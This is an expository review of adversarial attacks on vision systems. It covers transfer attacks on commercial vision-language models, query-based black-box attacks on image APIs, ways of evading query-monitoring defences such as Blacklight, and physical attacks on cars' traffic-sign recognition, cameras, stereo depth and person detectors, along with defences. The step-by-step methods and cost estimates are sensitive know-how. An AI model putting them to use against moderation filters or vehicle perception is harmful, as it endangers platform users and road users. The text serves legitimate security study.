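Liu and colleagues also looked at why attacks transfer between networks. On ImageNet, they found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles. This is evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that separately trained networks all resemble the same linear classifier, since the gradients of such networks should point in similar directions. However, the borders of the region in which each network gave the right label lined up closely, at least in the slice of image space that the researchers plotted. An attacker who pushes an image far enough along one network's gradient can therefore leave the correct region of another network too, which helps to explain why transfer needs such large changes.

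### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models give an attacker a more convenient substitute. Many of them process pictures with an image encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. A few encoders are very widely used. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes encoders such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, as shared components whose weaknesses carry over to every system built on them.

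Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained a second network to exploit this. It takes the embedding of any picture the attacker chooses, such as a violent scene, and produces a faint noise pattern δ. Training adjusts the network until adding the noise to an unrelated photograph x gives almost the same embedding as the chosen picture:

$$E(x+\delta) \approx E(x_{\text{target}})$$

The training used LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, and needed no labels. After training, the attacker can generate noise for a new target in a single pass, without querying the service. If someone added this noise to a harmless landscape, a moderation system might remove the image as violent.

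On an encoder closely related to the CLIP encoder used in training, the target's caption was the best match for the altered picture in 14.8% of cases and among the top ten matches in 48%. An earlier attack got the caption into the top ten less than 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues write that the attack "seamlessly transfers" to Gemini, Claude, Copilot and GPT, which seems too strong given how often it failed on such a similar encoder. Their quantitative test of commercial systems used 100 target images on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and the attacked model itself rated how relevant the picture was. If the question already contains the attacker's caption, this test is easier to pass than one that asks the model to describe the picture.

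*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attack is again targeted. It aims to make the model describe the altered picture as if it were a different one, and another language model judges whether the descriptions are similar enough. In a test of different sets of substitute models, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o 85% of the time and on Gemini 2.0 76% of the time, but on Claude 3.5 at most 17% of the time. Success rates depend almost as much on how the descriptions are judged. When the experimenters looked for matching keywords instead, success on GPT-4o was 70% on the most lenient standard, 43% on the next and 14% on the strictest. An attacker can therefore often get the main object misdescribed, but usually can't get the whole scene to match. Newer models have since replaced all of these,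 and because the rates differ so much between vendors, they are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on the newer models.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who wants more certainty can use the scores the target returns. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimate the gradient by sending slightly altered copies of an image and comparing their scores. Raising and lowering each pixel value in turn would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient, because a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values.

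They change every pixel at once instead. The attacker draws 25 patterns of random noise, u₁ to u₂₅, and sends two versions of the image for each, one with the pattern added and one with it subtracted. Suppose the target label is "dog". If adding a pattern gives a "dog" score of 0.040 and subtracting it gives 0.036, the pattern points partly in a useful direction, and the attacker gives it a weight in proportion to the difference. A pattern that gives 0.038 both ways gets no weight. With P for the "dog" score and σ for the strength of the noise, the estimate is

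$$g \approx \frac{1}{2 \cdot 25\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Fifty queries are too few to find the correct slope for each of 268,203 values, so most of the individual numbers in g will be badly wrong. But the errors are random, while the useful part of each pattern points in the same direction, so g points uphill on average. Projected gradient descent can then use g in place of the true gradient.

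At 50 queries per estimate, 200 steps take 10,000 queries. In 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries, after the first 2,500, for its detector of pornographic images. At that rate the whole attack costs $24. Even a tenfold price increase, to $240, would be unlikely to stop anyone with a serious motive.

### When the interface returns less

Many services return only some of the scores, and some return none. Ilyas and colleagues designed attacks for both cases. If the interface reports scores only for the top labels, an attacker who wants a picture of skiers to be labeled "dog" can't start from that picture, because the interface doesn't report a score for "dog". The attack instead starts from a picture of a dog and blends in the skiers a little at a time. Whenever "dog" is about to drop off the list, the attack adjusts the pixels to raise its score.

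If the interface returns labels without scores, the attacker can approximate the score by submitting 50 copies of the current image, each with different random noise, and counting how many are still labeled "dog". An image deep inside the "dog" region will keep its label through most of the noise, while one near the edge will lose it often. One gradient estimate requires 50 of these measurements, so a single step takes about 2,500 queries.

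The researchers tested all three versions on Inception v3, restricting their access to match each case. Each attempt used one photograph and a randomly chosen target label, with an ℓ∞ budget that let each pixel value change by at most 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255. They used 1,000 photographs, or 100 for the attack without scores. The last two columns show what the median number of queries would cost at Clarifai's 2018 rate and how long it would take under a limit of 1,000 queries a day.

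| What the interface returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 12 days |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 50 days |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 7.4 years |

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, Google's ready-made image-labelling service, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that weren't probabilities. They altered a picture of skiers so that it still looked like skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, followed by "dog like mammal" and, correctly, "snow". The attack used a perturbation budget of 0.1, twice the one used on Inception v3. They published only this example and gave no success rate for the service.

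*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler method that works if the interface returns precise scores. The method picks one direction at a time from a fixed list, tries adding it to the image and subtracting it, and keeps whichever change helps the attack. The researchers' program is under 20 lines long, and they also used it against Google Cloud Vision.

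### Walking along the decision boundary

The 2.7 million queries in the table are not the minimum for an attack that uses labels alone. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, start from an image that already has the wrong label, which may look nothing like the original, and bring it closer without losing that label. If any wrong answer will do, pure random noise can serve as the starting point. Each step has two parts:

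1. Move the image in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original the same, and ask the service whether the label is still wrong.
2. If it is, move slightly towards the original and ask again. Keep the result only if the label is still wrong.

The attack adjusts the size of the sideways move so that about half of the attempts succeed. The moves are too small if nearly all of them succeed, but the image would hardly get closer to the original if nearly all failed. The possible improvement shrinks towards zero as the image approaches the original.

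On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries to finish, averaged over 20 images, and its final changes to the images were about as small as those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. An attacker can stop much earlier. In one example, a picture that began as a Dalmatian clearly looked like a tiger cat to humans after about 10,000 queries, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

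Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai services, one that recognises over 500 brands and another that recognises over 10,000 celebrities, without using the scores Clarifai returned. They published five successful examples for each service but no success rate. Most of the examples had a mean squared change between 0.001 and 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, equivalent to a typical change of 8 to 25 steps out of 255, and some had faintly visible noise. The commercial models resisted the attack better than VGG-19 and other public classifiers.

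In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) reduced the number of queries by replacing the blind sideways moves with an estimate of the boundary's direction. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such attacks, sets out the steps. The attacker first finds a noisy image with the wrong label, then locates the boundary between it and the original by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary. Ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth of the original distance. Near the boundary, a little random noise can change the label, so the attacker sends a batch of noisy copies, checks which ones get the wrong label, and averages their directions to find out which way to move.

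Combining transfer with queries reduces the cost much further. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attacker uses 20 substitute models to build each image and the target's replies to improve it. The attack changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 photographs, using an average of 2.9 queries per image and changing each pixel value by at most 12 steps out of 255. The test was lenient because any change of top label counted, so even a change from "dog" to "mammal" would be a success. At Clarifai's old rate, the queries for each image would cost less than a cent.

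### Settings that raise the cost

The operator of a service chooses how much its interface reveals. In the table, which compares only one family of attacks, a targeted attack needs more than 200 times as many queries when the scores are hidden. The benefit is smaller against boundary methods, which make better use of labels. Hiding scores makes no difference against an attacker who submits a finished image built using other models.

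Rounding the scores gives a service only partial protection. If it rounds to two decimals, 0.040 and 0.036 both become 0.04, and the attacker can no longer measure the difference between them. Stronger noise would produce larger differences but a less accurate gradient, and rounding would not affect label-only attacks. Image formats also round pixel values. Ilyas and colleagues used noise with a strength of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, so most of it would be lost in an upload. Their attack on Google's service still succeeded, which shows that an attacker can find noise settings that work despite this rounding.

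The operator can also add randomness to the model, which Brendel and colleagues describe as a simple way to spoil gradient estimates from scores. They expect attacks that use only the final label to be less affected. All of these settings have a downside for honest customers. A shop that uses a recognition service to screen photographs may need exact scores to set its own decision threshold, and will want the same photograph to get the same score each time.

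Rate limits apply to each account, and an attacker can open more than one. With 50 accounts, the 12 days in the first row of the table fall to about six hours. Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that colluding users could divide the queries among themselves and remain hard to detect. Checking a payment card or a company's identity before granting access makes each extra account harder to open, so rate limits and account checks are much more useful together than separately.

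### Looking for an attack among the queries

A query attack may send 50 copies of one photograph that differ only in faint noise, then 50 more of a slightly changed version, which normal customers rarely do. Blacklight, a defence that Huiying Li and colleagues published in 2022, searches for these near-duplicates. It rounds the pixel values coarsely to remove faint noise, then cuts the image into many short, overlapping runs of pixels. For each run it computes a hash, a code that is the same whenever the data are the same, and it stores a small selection of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. The service can reject a new image that shares enough hashes with an earlier one. Blacklight compares images from all users, so attackers can't avoid it by spreading their queries over many accounts.

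In 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues showed how attackers can adapt to defences such as Blacklight, which reject images that are too similar to earlier queries. The attacker first uses rejections to find how strong the noise must be to get past the filter, then runs the usual attack with noise and steps just above that strength. The stronger noise makes each gradient estimate less accurate, but the attack can still make progress. Many attacks that Blacklight had stopped worked again after the researchers made this change.

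Monitoring can still make an attack harder if the operator penalises suspicious uploads. Suppose someone wants to get a banned picture past a moderation filter. The filter flags every query that lands on the wrong side of its decision boundary, and the operator may close the account after a few such uploads. The Boundary Attack is designed so that about half of its sideways moves fail. Ten thousand such moves would produce around 5,000 flagged uploads, so the supply of new accounts would limit the attacker far more than the price of queries.

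Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, also in 2023, proposed counting queries that trigger the filter separately from those that don't, and they redesigned existing attacks to trigger it less often. The search for the boundary shows the trade-off between triggering the filter less and sending more queries overall. Repeated halving finds the boundary to within a thousandth in ten queries, of which about five might trigger the filter. An attacker who starts on the permitted side and advances in steps of a thousandth may need up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one triggers it. The slower method suits an attacker with money and few accounts, but it sends a long series of nearly identical pictures, which Blacklight is designed to detect.

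An attacker who prepares the image on other models mostly avoids detection by query comparison, because the service receives only two or three versions of the picture and has little to compare. An image built entirely by transfer may be submitted only once.

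## Stickers on traffic signs and tests on commercial cars

An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign has far less control over the pixels than one who edits a digital file. In 2017 and 2018, researchers largely overcame this difficulty, at least for classifiers and detectors they ran themselves. Production cars have been harder to fool. In a test of four cars, 28 of 30 attack combinations never worked, though the other two worked every time.

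### Averaging over many views

Printing and photographing an image disturbs nearly all of the small changes that a digital attack relies on. The printer shifts the colours, the lens blurs neighbouring dots and the sensor adds noise. If the camera moves back a step, each printed dot lands on a different pixel. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues found that some printed adversarial examples still fooled a classifier through a phone camera, but they photographed the prints almost straight on.

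Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the disturbances into the search for the pattern. Write x for the colouring of an object's surface, x′ for the altered colouring, and v for one random view, meaning a combination of angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. The picture that the camera takes is then v(x′). Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for the colouring that gives the lowest average loss for the target label t:

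$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[-\log P(t \mid v(x'))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[d\big(v(x'),\,v(x)\big)\big]$$

The second term keeps the object looking like itself. It measures the colour difference d between the altered and original objects, on a scale that roughly matches human perception, and λ sets how much that difference counts. No computer can average over every possible view, so the method takes samples:

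1. Draw 40 random views of the object and render a picture of each.
2. Compute the loss for each picture, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Trace each gradient back to the points on the object's surface that those pixels show.
4. Average the results and change the surface colours by a small step.
5. Replace at least some of the views with new ones and repeat.

Suppose a change to the pattern raises the target's score by 0.3 from the front but lowers it by 0.1 in each of nine other views. An attack that uses only the front photograph would keep this change, but EOT would discard it because its average effect across the ten views is −0.06. EOT would rank a change that adds 0.05 in all ten views higher.

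Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make Inception v3 label it a rifle, a target they picked at random. They took 100 photographs while walking around it. Inception v3 labelled 82 of them "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label, and labelled 2 correctly. They also coloured a baseball to make the model label it "espresso", which it did in 59 of 100 photographs, and it labelled 10 correctly. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target. For example, the turtle's second most common label was "revolver".

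This was a white-box attack on one classifier, and it isn't guaranteed to work from views outside the range the attacker sampled. For the turtle, the simulated camera distance varied by only a fifth, whereas a car approaches a sign from tens of metres away. An attacker can sample a wider range, but Athalye and colleagues found that this generally requires a more visible change. Attackers also use EOT to make printed patches that hide people from detectors.

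### The dispute over stop signs

The turtle was a response to an earlier argument by Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, that a moving camera defeats physical attacks. They reasoned that a car sees a sign from many distances, so even if the pattern works at one of them, the detector will be right in most frames, and a majority vote over recent frames will find the sign.

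Researchers printed stop signs on A4 paper, altered them with standard digital attacks, and photographed them for YOLO, a widely used object detector. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by repeated gradient-sign steps. From 1.5 metres it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it in a Lincoln with a webcam on the windscreen. In one run YOLO mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise it handled the altered signs much as it did the clean ones. The test did not involve the car's own systems.

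None of these attacks had averaged over views, so the experiment showed that existing attacks failed but not whether better ones would. In one exception, prints made with the fast gradient sign method were more effective against a classifier from the greater distance, probably because their patterns were coarser and stayed visible.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put coarse patterns on a real stop sign. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, also minimises an average loss over views, but many of its views are real photographs of signs from different distances and angles. It adds a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce and a mask that confines the change to chosen areas. The researchers first let the optimiser alter the whole sign to see which parts mattered most. They then restricted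 it to a few black and white rectangles on those parts, which a passer-by might take for graffiti.

The researchers trained their own two sign classifiers, one on American signs and one on mostly German signs. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign once from each of 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The stickers made the American classifier label the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions, and made the other classifier label it "Speed Limit 80" from 12. For the drive-by test, they filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames with the American classifier and 87.5% with the other. A poster with subtler changes, covering the whole sign, succeeded in every frame with the American classifier.

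The experimenters got those rates with white-box attacks, on frames they had cropped to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the other.

The next dispute was over the cropping. A car needs a detector, which must find the sign in the whole scene before labelling it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiment. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Detectors place their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box varies, and they can also use the background. Close cropping had removed both complications. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical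 object that fools a detector.

Two months later, three of the four researchers who had claimed that detectors resist physical attacks reported patterns that fool both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though the changes had to be large (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). Eykholt's group first replied that same month in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), then published measurements in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). The group's new stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. *ShapeShifter* (2018) adapted EOT to attack Faster R-CNN. The original claim therefore did not last, but Eykholt's group still listed moving vehicles as an open question.

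### Four production cars on a car park roof

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, and claims to be the first to do so. One success can't show how common the weakness is, so Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). The cars are four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers call them C1 to C4 and don't say which is which.

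C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both, which gives five functions to attack. Wang's team tested only hiding attacks, which are meant to keep the car from detecting a sign. They used the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, an attack that Zhao and colleagues published in 2019, and one that Jia and colleagues published in 2022. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang's team rebuilt all three methods and computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave 30 combinations of method, substitute model and function.

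They tested each combination three times on the roof of an empty car park, on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. Each complete approach was one attempt, which succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that meant before the car passed it. The dashboard showed speed limits only as the car passed the sign, where the new limit starts. All five functions recognised the clean signs every time.

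| Car | Function | Remembers a sign once seen | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's method computed on YOLO v5 were the only attacks that worked, and each succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Jia's method had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. RP2 had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, yet worked on one of them. Published transfer rates therefore did not predict which attack would work on which car.

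With only three runs per combination, an attack that worked half the time would still fail every run in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. The low speed probably also made the attacks harder. A car covers 50 metres in about 22 seconds at 5 mph and in under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the slow car's camera captures many more images of the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four.

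The researchers can rule out the possibility that the failures occurred because the cars got the speed limit from a digital map instead of reading the signs. They had just put the signs up on a roof, so no map contained them.

The third column of the table comes from a separate experiment. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking drops a hidden object within about three seconds, but these cars seem to store the sign with its position and drop it only after passing that position.

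Wang and colleagues think this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. It can't be the only reason, because C1 has no such memory and all six attacks on it failed too. C2 has this memory for stop signs, so the two attacks that fooled it must have kept it from recognizing the sign for nearly the whole approach.

### How many correct readings a car needs

Suppose that a car takes ten readings of a stop sign on its approach, and that a sticker spoils each reading with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. If the system needs r correct readings before it accepts the sign, the chance that it misses the sign is

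$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_{k=0}^{r-1} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{10-k}$$

The last column of the next table shows the opposite attack, in which a poster caused the detector to report a nonexistent sign in 20% of readings.

| Correct readings needed | Real sign missed | False sign accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 89% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 6 (a majority) | 99% | 1% |

The same sticker is therefore a weak attack on one car and almost certain to work on another, even though both run the same model. The majority vote that Lu and colleagues expected to protect cars does so only while the attack spoils fewer than half the frames, and above that it helps the attacker. A system that acts on a single reading resists attacks that hide a sign well, but it easily accepts false signs.

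The readings are probably not independent, since neighbouring frames share nearly the same distance, angle and light. The same 80% success rate per frame could therefore produce different results. If a sticker spoiled only the first eight of ten readings on every approach, a system that needs one correct reading would never miss the sign, while a system that needs three would always miss it. If the sticker instead spoiled all ten readings on 80% of days and none on the rest, perhaps because of the light, both systems would miss the sign 80% of the time.

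Measurements by Wang and colleagues resemble the first of these patterns. They printed RP2's stop sign and tested it outdoors against the same model that the attack had used, so the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The sign fooled the model in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away and in 99.9% of frames from 20 to 25 metres. The rate was 65.4% from 15 to 20 metres, 23.8% from 10 to 15, 10.0% from 5 to 10, and 41.8% within 5 metres. The average across the six distance bands was 56.8%. A car that remembers the signs it has detected needs only one stretch where it can recognise the sign, and it has one between 5 and 10 metres, where the attack failed in 90% of frames.

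To put a number on this, they divide the approach into segments just long enough for the car to register a sign. With a detection distance of d, a speed of v and a registration time of t, there are d/(vt) segments, and a hiding attack has to win in all of them. If the experimenters measured success rates f₁ to fₙ in n equal distance bands, the estimated chance is

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

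At 25 mph and a registration time of 0.45 seconds, each segment is about five metres long and the exponent is 1. RP2's chance is then the product of the six rates above, or 0.65%. The researchers knew that one second was enough for registration, but they didn't know the cars' actual registration times. They averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

| Attack, with full knowledge of the model | Average success per frame | Estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach |
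|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed in only one segment of the approach. Zhao's false-sign poster fooled the detector in about a third as many frames as the hiding version did, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 87.6%, almost double that of the hiding attack. When the researchers transferred it to other models, the estimate was still 64.2%. They did not test false signs on the four cars, although their analysis indicated that this attack is easier than hiding a sign.

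The formula accounts for distance but still treats the segments as independent, so it would understate the danger of a sticker that works at every distance in one kind of light and at none in another. On the roof, each combination gave the same result in all three runs, so the outcome seems more likely to be fixed for a given car, sign and light than random from run to run.

### Light aimed at the sign or the camera

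*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented by Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues in February 2026, describes an attack that leaves no sticker to be found. The attacker puts a printed transparent film in front of an infrared torch and projects the pattern onto the sign. People can't see the pattern, but a camera without an infrared filter records it, and several makers leave the filter out so that their cameras work better at night. The equipment costs less than $50. The paper reports success rates of up to 100% with detection and classification models, including tests in a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h.

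The attacker needs the model's output probabilities to design the pattern. Zimmer and colleagues suggest getting them from a vehicle's debug interface or having a car owner watch the dashboard. A dashboard provides much less information because it shows a final label without a score, and in Wang's cars a speed limit appeared only after the car had passed the sign. The infrared results are for models, not for any named car's own sign recognition.

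In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke (2026) interferes with the camera instead of the sign. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). The short exposure keeps detail in bright areas and the long one in dark areas. The merging software assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. If the exposures last 1 and 16 milliseconds and a lamp flashes every 10 milliseconds, at least one flash always falls within the long exposure and washes it out, while the short exposure usually misses the flashes and stays dark. The merged picture may then be too dark or too bright, depending on how the software weights the two exposures.

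Domeke tested the attack on eight camera platforms, including smartphones, surveillance cameras and automotive cameras. On a camera from Wyze, which makes home security cameras, the flashing light triggered the low-visibility response in 10 out of 10 trials. Steady light never did so in 10 trials, and neither did flashes at random frequencies, so brightness alone doesn't explain the effect. The attacker doesn't need to know the merging method or synchronise exactly with the camera. The tests covered only components, so they don't show how a complete car would respond to a ruined picture, for instance by slowing down or handing control to the driver.

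For an attacker who can touch the camera, altering the lens is simpler than altering each object it sees. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a translucent lens sticker whose faint dots change how a classifier labels whatever the camera sees. Because anyone who inspects the lens may find the sticker, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) proposes a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover instead. The scratch produces a streak of light that looks like flare from a worn or dirty lens, so an owner would have little reason to suspect sabotage. Both attacks act on one component, the camera's optics, and are not evidence about any commercial car. They also affect a single vehicle, whereas an altered sign can affect every vehicle that passes.

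### Stripes and stereo depth

Some vehicles and many drones judge distance with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways, which engineers call the disparity. With the focal length f in pixels and the distance B between the cameras, the depth is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{\text{disparity}}$$

With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away. If the object is covered with identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a stripe in the left picture matches both its true match in the right picture and the neighbouring stripes, at shifts of 20 and 40 pixels. The software then has three equally good candidate distances, 15, 10 and 7.5 metres, and may choose the wrong one.

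Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Ordinary fences can cause the same error without an attacker. The team used simulations, a real vehicle and sensors at the university's test site. This goes beyond a component test, but the university names no production model, so the result doesn't establish that a car on sale would brake.

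The researchers also found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) suggests that this won't hold for every pattern. In its test, a plainly repeating patch was 7 metres from the cameras, and the depth model estimated its distance at 7.1 metres. The paper concludes that a small patch needs a more carefully designed structure to create enough ambiguity.

Sensors that don't depend on matching two pictures, such as radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), could catch the error. *DoubleStar* (2021), an earlier attack on stereo depth in drones and other devices, may therefore fail against vehicles that also carry one of them. Instead of relying on extra sensors, Rampazzi's team modified the conventional depth algorithms to recognise a repeated pattern and avoid accepting a wrong match.

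## Clothing and vehicle wraps that hide from object detectors

Hiding a person from a detector is harder than hiding a stop sign. Stop signs all have the same shape and colours, so an attacker knows almost exactly what the camera will see, but people differ in build, clothing, pose and the direction they face. In 2019, researchers made a printed square, about 40 cm wide, that still hid many different people from a detector, and others have since worked on whole outfits. Two projects brought the idea to a wide public in 2026, one with a shirt and one with a wrapped car, but the evidence that they work is much weaker.

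### Why every box has to go

YOLOv2, the version of YOLO that the stop-sign stickers fooled, divides an image into a grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide. A 416 by 416 pixel image has 13 by 13 cells, and each cell proposes five boxes, for 845 in total. Each box has a position, a width and height, a score for each class (such as person, dog or car) and an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains any object. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Where several of the remaining boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score.

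Suppose a detector places four overlapping boxes on one person, with scores of 0.92, 0.85, 0.71 and 0.44, and discards any box that scores below 0.40. An attack that lowers only the first score to 0.10 doesn't hide the person, because the detector still reports the second box. To hide the person, the attack must push all four scores below 0.40. Fooling a classifier is simpler because a single wrong label only has to score higher than the right one.

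### A patch on a piece of cardboard

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed an adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern optimised to change a model's output, for a person to hold in front of the body. They looked for the pattern that minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. As soon as the optimiser has pushed the top box down, another box becomes the highest and the optimiser starts on that one, so a single number takes care of all the boxes. The other two parts help the pattern survive printing and filming:

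$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{p} \min_{c}\,|p-c| \qquad L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{p}\sqrt{r_p^2+d_p^2}$$

The non-printability score, L_nps, measures how far each patch pixel p is from the nearest colour c that a common printer can produce, so an unprintable colour such as fluorescent green adds to the loss. The total variation, L_tv, uses r and d, the differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. Large differences raise the loss, which steers the optimiser away from fine speckle that a camera would blur. Thys and colleagues set α and β by trial.

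They optimised the patch on photographs of pedestrians:

1. Run the detector on the photographs and record where it finds people.
2. Paste the patch at the same place in each person's box, after randomly changing its size, brightness and contrast, adding noise and rotating it by up to 20 degrees (a form of expectation over transformation).
3. Run the detector again and compute the loss.
4. Change the patch's pixels to lower the loss, leaving the network's weights alone, and go back to step 2.

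The detector supplies the bounding boxes, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand. An attacker with footage from the target camera could therefore tailor a patch to that scene.

The researchers compared several versions on a separate set of photographs, with a detection threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Optimised to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
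| Optimised to lower "person" score × objectness | 39.3% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The first row is 100% by construction, because the detector's own output defined who counted as a person. The noise patch, which was not optimised, hid 13% of people, so about 61 of the 74 percentage points that the best patch removed are due to its pattern. Patches optimised on the class score tended to make the detector report a different object. One such patch came to look like a teddy bear and would probably work less well against a detector without a teddy bear label.

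All of these figures come from patches pasted into images by software. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch and found that it worked "quite well" when held in the right position, but they gave no rate. The patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

### What masking can guarantee

A patch occupies one small region, and a defender who knew where it was could simply cover it up. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a way to do this for image classifiers without knowing the location. Their method, double masking, works as follows:

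1. Cover part of the image with a mask and classify what remains. Repeat with the mask in other positions, chosen so that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is.
2. If every masked copy gets the same label, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority, keep its mask in place and add every possible second mask in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
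4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a dog "cat". Most masks miss the patch, so most masked copies of the image are still labeled "cat". The mask that covers the patch gives "dog", and adding a second mask doesn't change the label because the patch is already hidden. Another mask might cover half of the patch and give "fox". One of the second masks will then cover the whole patch and change the label to "dog", so "fox" fails the test.

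This leads to a proof that if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the answer, whatever is printed on it, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. One mask in the first round removes the patch, and that copy gets the right label, so a wrong label can't be unanimous. A wrong minority label fails the second round because one of the second masks removes the patch. If the right label is in the minority, the copy without the patch passes the second round.

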